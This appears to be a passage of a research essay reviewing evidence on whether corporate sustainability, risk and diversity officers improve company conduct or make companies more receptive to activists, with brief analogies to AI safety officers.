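Suppose a new CSO publishes the company's first sustainability report and announces a target for reducing emissions in the same year that strong demand raises factory output by 10%. The company will score better on disclosure, and its rating may rise, even though its emissions go up. A researcher could conclude that the CSO helped or did harm, depending on whether the study measures disclosure or emissions.

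KLD recorded both "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. Peters and colleagues used only the concerns because a 2009 study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's environmental concerns reflected companies' actual performance more accurately than its strengths did. Subtracting concerns from strengths to get a net score didn't solve the problem. If the same holds for the ratings that Fu and colleagues used, their larger result, the fall in irresponsible activity, is also the more reliable one.

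A rating can also count the sustainability post whose effect a researcher wants to test. Strand found that companies with a sustainability executive in the top management team were more likely to appear in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. Peters and colleagues take this as a sign that the index's administrators count the post in a company's favor. If so, a company could improve its standing by appointing an officer, before that officer had done anything.

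The problem is worse when the data come from the company itself. *The Impact of Chief Sustainability Officers on Environmental Performance* (2023) covers 71 listed Korean companies from 2017 to 2020, all of which chose to publish sustainability reports. The researchers read those reports and gave each company up to ten points for environmental performance. A company could score well without reducing its emissions, because it could earn points for planning to reduce them, committing to zero emissions, supporting environmental organizations or disclosing its environmental practices.

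The other two scores, one for the CSO and sustainability team and one for the company's sustainability practices, came from the same reports. A company that writes long, detailed reports will tend to score well on all three, which would link them even if the officer had no influence. Even so, the link between the CSO and environmental performance was weak. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least that strong about 8 or 9 times in 100, and researchers usually want that figure below 5.

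Once the Korean researchers accounted for sustainability practices, the separate link between having a CSO and environmental performance disappeared. They conclude that CSOs improve environmental performance by improving these practices. This is plausible, but the result could also arise because the scores for practices and performance measure much the same thing. Both consist largely of activities that a company describes in its report.

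Emissions data avoid some of these problems but have others. The Environmental Protection Agency's inventory relies on companies' own reports. It covers only certain chemicals and can't show whether a company treats its employees well or sells safe products. A company can also lower its total by selling a dirty factory, which goes on polluting under another owner. Still, emissions data can reveal things that ratings miss. US companies release more toxic chemicals in years when they just meet or beat investors' earnings forecasts, and the pattern is stronger among companies with high environmental ratings.

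A good rating is therefore weak evidence that a company pollutes little, and low pollution is no evidence that it behaves well in other areas. When a study reports better "sustainability performance" under a CSO, the company may have cut its pollution, improved its conduct in other areas, or improved only its paperwork.

### Which came first, the officer or the improvement?

Better data would not show whether a CSO improves a company's behavior, because companies that appoint one differ from those that don't. In an invented example, ten companies have old, dirty factories. In year 1, each gets a new chief executive who starts replacing the equipment. At the beginning of year 4, each chief executive also appoints a CSO, who writes reports and changes nothing else. Another ten companies have cleaner factories and never appoint a CSO. The table gives average emissions per company in tons.

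| Year | Companies that appoint a CSO | Companies that never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 80 |
| 2 | 130 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 80 |
| 4 (CSO starts) | 110 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 |

One researcher compares companies with and without a CSO in years 4 and 5. Those with a CSO emit 105 tons on average and the others emit 80, so having a CSO seems to be associated with 25 tons more pollution.

A second researcher compares each company with its own past. Companies that appointed a CSO emitted an average of 130 tons in years 1 to 3 and 105 tons afterward, while emissions at the other companies did not change. This time the CSO seems to have cut pollution by 25 tons, or 19%.

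Both calculations are correct, but the CSO had no effect on emissions, which were falling by 10 tons a year before the appointment and kept falling at the same rate. The first researcher mistook an existing difference for an effect of the post, an example of selection. The second credited the CSO with a trend that began under the chief executive. A related problem is reverse causation, where the company's conduct leads to the appointment. A company might create the post because it has improvements to advertise, or because it has just caused a scandal.

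A company's worst year is usually followed by a better one, whoever is in charge. A company that appoints a CSO at its lowest point, such as after a scandal, will tend to improve anyway, and the officer may get the credit. In the data that Peters and colleagues used, each extra concern on a company's earlier record was associated with an additional improvement of 0.28 concerns over the next four years, even after controlling for the appointment of a CSO.

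The bias can run in either direction. In a 2014 study of 46 of the world's largest corporations, Strand found that some had created such posts in anticipation of problems and others in response to them. A comparison between companies could make CSOs look useless if the sample included many reactive appointments, and would make them look more effective than they are if it consisted of ambitious companies.

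Researchers have several ways of dealing with this, but each has limitations. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each company was to have a CSO from its known characteristics, then compares companies with similar likelihoods. They still found higher pollution after matching, so an obvious difference such as company size is a less likely explanation.

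But matching accounts only for characteristics that a researcher has data on. Suppose a researcher matched the appointing companies in the example with others that also emitted 120 tons in year 3, but whose emissions were not falling. The appointing companies would average 15 tons less than their matches over the next two years, and the researcher would again credit the CSO. The new chief executive's plans, which explain the whole difference, would not appear in a standard database. This is a serious gap in studies of real companies, because sustainability budgets closely follow the chief executive's attitude.

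Another approach is to compare each company with itself over time, either with firm fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between companies, or by analyzing changes, as Peters and colleagues did. This would keep a researcher from blaming the CSO for factories that were always dirty, but the researcher could still make the second researcher's mistake of attributing an existing trend to the CSO.

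The 20% fall in toxic releases from US factories is open to the same doubt. A difference-in-differences estimate is convincing only if emissions at the two groups of companies would have moved in parallel without the appointments. Similar trends in the years before an appointment would support that assumption, but the estimate could still be misleading if a new chief executive arrived at the same time as the CSO.

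The Korean study did less to deal with the problem. It adjusted for the year, industry and several company characteristics such as size and debt, but it didn't compare each company with its own past. Its findings could therefore be due to companies that took sustainability seriously for other reasons.

It would help more to have a statistical instrument, which is something that changes a company's chance of appointing a CSO but has no other connection with its conduct. A lottery that decided which companies had to appoint one would be a perfect instrument, but real instruments are hard to find. Appointments by competitors could prompt a company to follow, but they may not qualify, because the new law or customer demand that led to them may also have influenced conduct across the industry.

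Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a clear instrument. They used a Heckman correction, which first models which companies appoint a CSO and then adjusts the main estimates accordingly. Without an instrument, this adjustment depends heavily on its statistical assumptions. The first step also explained little about which companies appointed a CSO. After the correction, they still found no average effect and still found later gains at companies with good records, but the correction is too weak to show that the CSO caused those gains.

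None of the companies in these studies received a CSO at random, so the falls in irresponsible activity and in factories' toxic releases are best taken as reasons to think that some CSOs reduce harm, not as estimates of what appointing another CSO would achieve.

### What a yes-or-no variable leaves out

Most of these studies record only whether a company has a CSO, so they treat a company whose officer can only write a memo the same as one whose officer can stop a launch.

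Researchers define "CSO" differently. Fu and colleagues required a seat in the top management team, while Peters and colleagues accepted posts that could be several levels lower. Black and colleagues report that 11% of companies had a CSO in 2007, which would be about 160 companies if their data covered the whole index. Weinreb Group, using a narrower definition, counted 29 among all US public companies in 2011. Studies that disagree about the effect of a CSO may therefore have examined different kinds of jobs.

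Mixing strong and weak posts can also hide a real effect. If a quarter of CSOs had enough authority to remove one concern from their company's record and the rest achieved nothing, the average effect would be a quarter of a concern. Judging by the uncertainty in the three-year results of Peters and colleagues, an average effect would have to be about half a concern to be distinguishable from chance. Their study would probably have missed the smaller effect, so its finding of no average benefit is compatible with a minority of CSOs having a large effect.

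The opposite error is also possible. Fu and colleagues found a fall in irresponsible activity, but if a few powerful officers produced all of it, a company that created a weak post because of that finding would see no benefit.

A yes-or-no variable for having a CSO also can't show how the officer achieved anything. It doesn't record whether the CSO delayed a product or moved a budget, or whether the chief executive overruled the CSO's objections. When a company's record improves, the data don't show whether the CSO forced the change or someone else made it.

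The evidence is also old. The American data end in 2008 for Peters and colleagues, in 2011 for Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi and in 2014 for Fu and colleagues, all well before the wave of appointments in 2020 and 2021. CSOs were rarer in those earlier years, and companies may have appointed them for different reasons. A company that appointed one in 2021 may have been copying others, but a yes-or-no measure of whether a company has a CSO treats it the same as one that did so in 2005.

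## Does authority matter more than the title?

Authority probably matters more than the title, although the best evidence comes from banks. Banks with senior, well-paid risk officers and attentive directors did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. When a law later made other banks create the post, their risk did not fall. The officers' authority may explain the difference, but so may the attitude of the banks that chose to grant it.

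A chief risk officer's job is to keep a bank's total risk within limits its leaders accept. The post is easier to study than a CSO's because listed banks publish a good deal about who holds it and a bank's losses soon affect its share price.

### Rank, pay and losses at 72 banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American banking groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and other filings to score the strength of each bank's risk controls in each year from 1994 to 2009.

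Four of the six items in the score concern the officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk has at least one independent member who has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than average.

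Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six items into one score using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to items that tend to occur together. A high score therefore means that a bank has most of the usual features of a strong risk department. The weights don't depend on which features reduced losses.

Pay is a rough measure of a risk officer's power, and many of the pay figures in Ellul and Yerramilli's study are estimates. Banks have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, who included the risk officer in about a fifth of cases. For the other officers, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest. They argue that this overstates the power of weak officers and so makes a link between power and safety harder to find.

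The main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. Banks with stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) had about 11% lower tail risk.

The link also holds over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the same difference in score was associated with 5% lower tail risk when they compared banks with one another, and 13% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. By the 13% estimate, a bank with a market value of $10 billion would lose about $410 million on an average bad day instead of $470 million.

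It is less clear how the controls helped. Banks with high scores seemed to hold fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks. Scores were not clearly related to derivatives trading during the crisis either.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the risk officer's relative pay separately from the quality of the board committee. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with the committee. Over the longer period, banks that paid their risk officer relatively well had lower tail risk than other banks. But when each bank was compared with itself over time, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk. The evidence is therefore stronger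 for the controls combined than for a powerful officer alone. *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, also links tail risk to the board's practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

The score does not measure decision rights, such as whether the officer could block a loan or a trade. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who warned senior management about subprime lending but could not restrain it. Rank and pay may not show whether an officer lacks that power.

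### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the risk officer's place in the hierarchy at 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. About 13% had a risk officer on the executive board, the group of top managers, and these banks' share returns were no better than those of the others.

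The reporting line seemed to matter much more than the title. In a smaller group of 85 mostly larger banks, the average share price fell by 26%. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, Aebi and colleagues estimated that share returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity followed the same pattern.

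Aebi and colleagues explain this as a conflict of interest. They recommend that the chief executive and the officer both report to the board, because a chief executive who wants growth may ignore an officer whose job is to limit it.

These very large differences depend on very few banks. Of the 85, seven had an officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. A failure or lucky escape at one or two of them could change the result a great deal. Aebi and colleagues also say they had no valid instrument to help separate cause from coincidence.

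The result for chief executives is also hard to explain by authority alone. Aebi and colleagues report that before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer. Reporting to the chief executive should give an officer more authority, yet banks with that arrangement did worse. Perhaps some chief executives took over risk management because their banks were already in a dangerous position.

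Their findings on board committees are easier to interpret. They estimate that banks with a risk committee had worse returns than banks without one unless the committee met at least seven times a year. The average committee met about four times a year.

### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American banking law, came close to providing the experiment that studies of CSOs lack. It required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee. Some banks already had both, while others had to create them.

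Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to appoint an officer with banks that were also subject to the law but already had one, and banks just above the $50 billion threshold with banks just below it. Neither comparison showed that an officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence of an increase. Risk committees made no difference. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons.

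The law required these officers to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so on paper they had more than a title. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether officers actually reported this way, so they counted any executive with the word "risk" in their title. The study therefore mainly tests the effect of having the title. It could also have missed a modest benefit, because few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold.

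Appointing a risk officer can even make a bank less cautious. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply after they appointed chief risk officers. The paper suggests one reason is that the officers had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given level of risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Kim Pernell explained that officers cut banks' safety margins because these did not seem to serve shareholders. Other managers may also have become less careful because someone else was now responsible for caution.

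More authority would have made such officers more dangerous. The five tests of authority measure how much an officer can do, but the officer's aims matter just as much. An AI safety officer who tries to get every model as close as possible to the permitted limit could have a veto and rarely use it.

### Making someone responsible for diversity

Diversity officers are a closer match for CSOs, since their work may conflict with managers' habits and has no obvious effect on profits. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) asked whether making someone responsible for diversity helps. They combined a survey of when 708 American workplaces started their diversity programs with the workforce figures those workplaces reported to the government between 1971 and 2002.

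They compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for national trends and many other factors, including lawsuits and the local labor market. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted each measure. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
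| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |

Committees and full-time staff were the only measures in the table that helped all three groups. The absolute changes were modest. At the average workplace that appointed full-time staff, white women's share of management rose from 15.7% to 17.1%, and black men's from 2.1% to 2.4%.

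Having someone responsible also made some other programs work better. Mentoring programs alone did little for black women, but in workplaces that also had a committee, diversity staff or an affirmative action plan, the odds for black women were about 35% higher with mentoring than without it. Kalev and colleagues argue that a new goal tends to get lost among the other demands on managers unless somebody has the job of pursuing it.

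This is good evidence that actually making someone responsible does more than training, but weaker evidence of how much power that person needs. Kalev and colleagues recorded whether a workplace had full-time staff, but not how senior they were. Their data also group nearly all managers in one category, so the gains may have come mostly in the lower ranks.

Committees may have succeeded partly because their members came from different departments and levels of management, so some probably had more say over hiring than a specialist would. Kalev and Dobbin later studied more than 800 companies in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*. They again found large benefits from task forces and from recruitment programs led by managers, while policies that existed mainly on paper often backfired. Giving responsibility to people who already have power may work better than creating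 a new post that might not gain any.

### What this adds to the CSO studies

Studies of CSOs contain little comparable evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues studied more senior CSOs than Peters and colleagues did and found more favorable results, as one would expect if rank matters. But the two studies also covered different years and measured conduct differently.

The best available figures on reporting lines come from Trellis, which found that budgets were safer under the chief executive than under finance. That seems to conflict with the results for banks, but a larger budget doesn't necessarily reduce harm. The research on highly paid CSOs has a similar limitation, because it measured share prices and operating performance rather than harm.

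The evidence on committees is more consistent across the two fields. Having a committee seems to achieve little by itself, whether it oversees sustainability or a bank's risks. Sustainability committees seem to do more when their members have relevant expertise, but it is less certain that expertise helps in banks. Ellul and Yerramilli count a committee member's experience in finance as a strength, but Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance did no better in the crisis and, by some estimates, worse.

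### Were the careful companies careful already?

The selection problem in the CSO studies also applies to authority. A company willing to listen may give its officer high rank, good pay and access to the board, and may avoid harm for reasons unrelated to the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this view in banks' reactions to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their controls most, although they should have if banks chose controls to suit the risks they faced. Their controls remained weaker than other banks' in the following years. This suggests that a lasting attitude to risk shaped both the controls and the losses.

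Such an attitude can't fully explain the main result, however, because tail risk also fell when an individual bank's controls became stronger. The banks with strong controls also weren't always cautious. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses tended to score higher on controls, which should make strong controls look less effective than they are.

A change in attitude to risk is harder to rule out. Banks with high scores were more likely to have replaced their chief executive the year before, and a new chief executive might both strengthen the risk department and cut risky lending. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for a change of chief executive in some of their tests, but no database records a new chief executive's attitude to risk.

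Ellul and Yerramilli also used an instrument for each bank's controls, the average improvement in controls among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. This average helped predict the bank's own controls in later years and should have had little to do with its own attitude to risk. Stronger controls were still linked to lower tail risk. But a 1999 law had let banks expand into new businesses, and if banks of similar size responded in similar ways, their later risks could be alike for that reason. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

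The banks that Dodd-Frank forced to appoint an officer may have seen no benefit because the officers lacked authority, or because the banks were unwilling to change. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to study a law that gave officers real authority at reluctant companies.

The rules for American government contractors require a contractor to give its affirmative action officer "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to do the job. Kalev and colleagues found that some diversity programs worked better at contractors, but that being a contractor brought no general improvement by itself. Many contractors never wrote the plans the rules required or failed to update them, so even a detailed legal requirement may not give an officer much power if nobody enforces it.

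Willingness and authority may also matter at different times. A chief executive who cares about safety can give an officer protection from dismissal and direct access to the board, and both could remain after that chief executive leaves. Companies that differ only in these protections might behave alike under a sympathetic leader and very differently under the next one. None of the bank studies tests this.

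### What banks have that other companies lack

Banks are an unusually favorable setting for a responsibility post. A bad loan eventually costs the bank money, so a risk officer can appeal to the bank's own interest. Regulators also examine banks closely and can demand changes, which gives the officer a powerful ally.

Sustainability only partly meets these conditions. Companies can measure fuel use and toxic releases, but much of the damage from pollution falls on people outside the company. Kanashiro and Rivera Cayupi's results suggest that strict regulation can give a CSO some of the backing that a bank's risk officer has. A CSO has neither reliable measurements nor regulatory backing for harms that are legal and hard to measure.

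AI safety has less in common with banking. A company can count how often a model fails a test, but the test may not resemble the way people will use the model. The severe harms that safety frameworks address are too rare for a company to build up a yearly record of losses, and outsiders would suffer most of the damage. Regulators also have far less experience with AI models than with bank loans.

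Timing also makes the comparison harder. Banks with strong controls had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years, and Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce a bank's returns in good times. An AI safety officer who delays a launch has the same problem, because the company can see at once what it loses from the delay but may not see the benefit unless a competitor's similar release goes wrong.

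## Do companies with responsibility officers concede more to activists?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the closest study, large American companies became more willing than similar companies to settle with activist shareholders after creating a board committee on social responsibility or beginning to publish a social responsibility report. But the study examined committees and reports rather than executives, and a settlement may be a promise that requires little of the company. There is better evidence that media coverage, reputation and politics affect whether a company concedes.

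### Ally or buffer

A responsibility executive could make concessions more likely by being an ally inside the company for its critics. Critics know whom to call, and the officer can explain to the chief executive why the complaint matters. The officer and their staff may even want the same change. In Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change*, Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, points out that producing a social responsibility report takes expertise that most companies lack, so they have to hire people who have it, many of them former activists.

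But the officer could also be a buffer, absorbing criticism so that the rest of the company doesn't have to change. Such an officer meets the critics, invites them to a forum and publicizes the company's good works. In 2013, McDonnell and King described how companies under attack use such publicity to dilute an accusation without denying it, protecting their image without conceding anything or even acknowledging the campaign.

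Suppose campaigners want a clothing company to stop buying from a factory that locks its fire exits. A responsibility officer who acts as an ally would persuade the company to drop the factory or make it unlock the doors. One who acts as a buffer would persuade the company to join an industry working group on factory safety. The campaigners might accept either response and end their campaign, so a researcher who counted only how many campaigns ended in agreement couldn't tell the ally from the buffer. The same officer could also be an ally when a demand is cheap to meet and a buffer when it is expensive.

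### Measuring how readily a company yields

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 American companies from 1993 to 2009. They chose the companies at random from those that had existed since before 1990 and had appeared at some point in the study years in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. For each year, they counted the boycotts the press reported against each company and the social-issue proposals its shareholders submitted.

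A shareholder proposal is a written request for shareholders to vote on at a company's annual meeting. At the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of the company's stock for a year could submit one, so activist groups bought small stakes to do so. The animal rights group PETA said in 2010 that it held stock in more than 80 companies. These proposals almost never win a majority. Of 1,181 submitted to the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014, four did, and even a majority rarely binds the board. Activists use them mainly to draw attention to an issue and give the company a reason to negotiate.

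Companies that received proposals about environmental risk responded in three ways. Gillette agreed to the request in 2003, and the sponsors withdrew their proposal. General Electric let its shareholders vote in 1998. Mead Corporation asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot, and received it in 2001. McDonnell and colleagues counted a withdrawal as receptive, a vote as neutral and a request to exclude the proposal as hostile.

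They then combined each company's responses in a year into one receptivity score. If *P* is the number of proposals withdrawn, *N* the number the company tried to exclude and *V* the total it received, the score is:

- (*P*² − *PN*) / *V*² if *P* is larger than *N*
- (*PN* − *N*²) / *V*² if *N* is larger than *P*
- 0 if they are equal

The score runs from −1, for a company that fought every proposal, to 1, for a company that agreed to every one. A company that received four proposals, settled two and put two to a vote would score 0.25. In years without a proposal, McDonnell and colleagues carried over the company's last score, assuming that activists would judge the company by how it had treated the previous group. Leaving those years out did not change their results.

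McDonnell and colleagues studied what they call "social management devices", structures or practices that help a company manage its social strategy and show its commitment to social responsibility. A CSO would fit that description, but they coded only annual social responsibility reports and board committees whose official descriptions mentioned social responsibility, social policy, public policy or environmental issues. They did not record whether a company had a CSO or any other executive in charge of these matters.

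### What happened after companies adopted a committee or a report

Each additional boycott or proposal a company faced in one year was associated with 16% higher odds that it would start a report the next year and 26% higher odds that it would create a committee. McDonnell and colleagues count both results as statistically significant, though the result for reports is borderline. Boycotts mainly predicted committees, and proposals mainly predicted reports. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a boycott threatens a company's reputation, so the company wants a way to talk to critics, while a proposal worries investors, who want information.

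Although 194 of the proposals asked for a report or a fuller one, only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request. Few of the first reports therefore appear to have been concessions.

McDonnell and colleagues paired each company that adopted a report or committee with one that had seemed about as likely to adopt it that year but did not. They compared how the two companies' receptivity scores changed from the year before the adoption to the year after. The table shows these changes, adjusted for company size, financial performance, news coverage and other factors.

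| Adopted | Adoptions | Change at adopters | Change at matched companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 77 | +0.066 | −0.166 | 0.232 |
| Committee | 44 | +0.135 | −0.126 | 0.261 |
| Either | 121 | +0.085 | −0.147 | 0.232 |

All three gaps are statistically significant, though the one for committees is barely so. They are also fairly large. If every company received one proposal, a gap of 0.23 would mean that 23 more companies in every 100 settled it instead of putting it to a vote. The gap was still 0.15 two years after the adoption and 0.21 after four.

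But most of the overall gap comes from the matched companies, which became less receptive. The adopters' scores rose by only 0.085, which could easily be chance, judging by the standard errors. A report or committee may therefore have done more to keep companies from becoming less receptive to activists than to make them more receptive. Activists would still benefit from that, but it differs somewhat from the growing openness that McDonnell and colleagues describe.

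A company that had already decided to work with its critics might create a committee as part of that plan, so the committee may not be the reason it concedes more. McDonnell and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. If the companies that created committees were becoming more responsible in general, their social responsibility ratings should also have risen, but they did not. This is not a strong test, because the ratings had large gaps that the researchers filled with statistical estimates.

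If the ratings are accurate, these companies settled more without behaving better. In the full sample, companies with receptive scores also had no better ratings than companies with hostile ones.

Nike, the main example, shows how hard it is to tell whether responsibility committees lead to concessions or follow them. Nike published its first social responsibility report and created a board committee in 2001, after years of protest over sweatshops. But it had already adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999, after protests at more than 40 universities, so the committee can't have started the change, though it may have helped Nike continue it.

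The main result also does not settle whether a committee is an ally or a buffer. Activists withdraw a proposal if the company makes the change they want, but they also withdraw it if they accept a smaller concession, which lets the company avoid a public vote on an embarrassing subject. Both cases get the same receptivity score. The result counts only against the simplest version of the buffer prediction, in which a committee lets a company refuse more often.

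### From a committee to an executive

No study appears to test whether having a CSO or similar officer by itself makes a company more likely to settle a shareholder proposal or give in to a boycott. How far the result for committees applies to officers depends on why committees worked.

McDonnell and colleagues think a committee helps because it makes particular directors responsible for the company's social record and lets them monitor it. Shareholders seem to consider that record when they vote on directors. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How do shareholder votes enhance a company's CSR performance?*, members of social responsibility committees get fewer votes after bad news about it. A CSO doesn't face that vote and usually answers to another executive, so the committee result is a better guide to officers with direct access to the board than to those without it.

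The result for reports may be closer to the CSO's work, because CSOs already spend much of their staff and money on reporting. King suggests that reports made companies more receptive through the experts who wrote them. If so, a CSO with a good team should have a similar effect. But a company can also buy a report from a consultancy and learn very little from it.

Researchers could probably test this directly by combining companies' announcements of new CSOs with the record of proposals that McDonnell and colleagues used. That record comes from an archive that the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of activist investors, has kept for decades. Departures might be more informative than appointments, because companies often appoint an officer while under pressure. If the officer was the critics' ally, settlements should become rarer once the post is empty, as it now is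 at AT&T, Boeing and Honeywell.

A researcher would also have to account for the chief executive's politics, which *Out of character* examines as a possible reason Fortune 500 companies create an executive post for social responsibility.

### Which critics get through

The department where an officer works may affect which critics the company listens to. In *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, Delmas and Toffel (2008) asked why factories under similar pressure respond differently. They propose that each department at head office deals with its own set of outsiders and passes on their concerns. Lawyers deal with regulators and with complaints from local communities, activists and the media. Marketing staff deal with customers and watch competitors. An outsider whose usual contact is in a powerful department is more likely to be heard.

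A survey in late 2003 received complete answers from 493 environmental managers at American facilities in heavily polluting industries. The managers rated, on five-point scales, how much the company's legal department, its marketing department and various outside groups had each influenced the facility to improve its environmental performance.

Where managers rated the legal department's influence one point higher, receptivity to communities, environmental groups, regulators and the media was 23% higher. Where they rated marketing's influence one point higher, receptivity to customers, suppliers and competitors was 34% higher. For the first group, a typical difference in outside pressure had about a fifth of the effect of a typical difference in the legal department's influence. Delmas and Toffel measured that pressure with state-level data such as environmental policies and membership of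 environmental organizations.

The same manager supplied both ratings, which weakens the result, because a manager who feels pressured by everyone will tend to give everyone high scores. Delmas and Toffel checked for this bias and found that no single factor explained most of the variation in the answers, which makes the bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Facilities that were more receptive to customers and competitors were further along in adopting ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental problems that sets no specific pollution limits. Those more receptive to regulators, communities and activists were more likely to join voluntary government programs. They also seemed less keen on ISO 14001, though the evidence for that is weaker. Delmas and Toffel suggest that lawyers may dislike the standard because its audits can uncover violations.

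Although Delmas and Toffel did not ask about sustainability departments, their results bear on the growing share of CSOs who report through the legal department. If those results are right, such a CSO has a better chance of getting activists a hearing than one in marketing, who would be more useful to customers. But the lawyers may then steer the company away from concessions that could produce evidence against it, such as a promise to inspect its suppliers and publish what it finds.

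### Reputation, media and politics

No study compares having a responsibility officer with all the other reasons a company might concede to activists, so these reasons can't be ranked. But the evidence for some of the others is more direct, because researchers have measured concessions to actual campaigns.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had already declined. About 25% of the companies conceded, according to a summary of King's work by the Scholars Strategy Network. McDonnell and colleagues found a similar rate, 22%, in their sample of boycotts.

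King had predicted that companies with falling sales would be more likely to concede, but the main findings concern media attention and reputation, which suggests that sales matter less than he expected. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he says that a typical boycott has little impact on revenue. An officer who wants the company to concede would therefore usually do better to emphasize bad publicity than lost customers.

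In McDonnell and colleagues' data, adopting a report or committee was associated with a rise in receptivity of 0.15 to 0.23 over periods of two to four years afterwards. A place on Fortune magazine's list of most admired companies was associated with a rise of 0.15 to 0.27 over the same periods, though the comparison is rough. These data link receptivity to a good reputation, while King's result links it to a damaged one. Both could be true if companies yield when they have a reputation to protect and also when they have just lost part of it.

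Concessions also depend on a company's politics. *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* (Gupta and Briscoe, 2020) examined 558 protests against Fortune 500 companies from 2001 to 2015. Companies whose members leaned liberal conceded more than those whose members leaned conservative, even when the analysis accounted for the politics of the issue. Gupta and Briscoe argue that this is because liberal decision-makers more readily accept that their company's activities are connected to the problem the protesters describe. If so, an officer at a conservative company would first have to convince decision-makers of that connection.

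The chief executive's politics may matter earlier, when people decide whether to make a demand. *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) examined when lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender employees formed groups at major companies between 1985 and 2004, when doing so seemed risky. Employees were more likely to organize under a chief executive whose political donations indicated liberal views, especially if that executive was powerful. The study covered activism, not concessions, but it suggests that potential critics look for signs that company leaders will be receptive. A respected responsibility executive could be such a sign.

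Counting concessions could give the wrong impression of what an officer does. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists mostly target the companies that have been most receptive and those that have been most resistant. If so, a company that appoints an officer and becomes easier to talk to may receive more demands. It could make more concessions than before while also refusing more often.

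A company's response also depends on who its critics are and what they ask for. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) collected data on more than 600 actions that groups in the United States took over environmental issues from 1971 to 2003. They argued that a group's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of the group, its request and the company. *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), a brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, reports that companies respond more to wealthier groups and to requests that the public seems to think legitimate. Companies are also more likely to agree when the group has targeted several of them at once.

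Good timing can also help a campaign succeed. In *NGO Activism*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026) studied 2,500 campaigns against American companies. Campaigns launched before the annual meeting made shareholder proposals more successful and improved companies' environmental and social performance. Campaigns at the meeting got far more attention but had little immediate influence. Early campaigns may work partly because a responsibility officer still has time to negotiate, but Fioretti and colleagues explain the results by how activist groups build credibility.

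Companies' willingness to settle can also change much faster than the number of officers. Georgeson's *2024 Proxy Season Review* (2024) covers about 1,000 American shareholder proposals a year, on governance as well as social issues. Sponsors withdrew 23% of them in 2023 but only 15% in 2024, while the share that companies left off the ballot rose from 9% to 14% as the SEC granted more requests to exclude proposals. By then nearly every major corporation had a sustainability officer of some kind, according to Proxy Preview's *Letter From The Publisher*, so merely having one didn't stop companies from settling less. All these figures are a loose guide to demands on AI companies, which involve different critics and a faster-moving industry.

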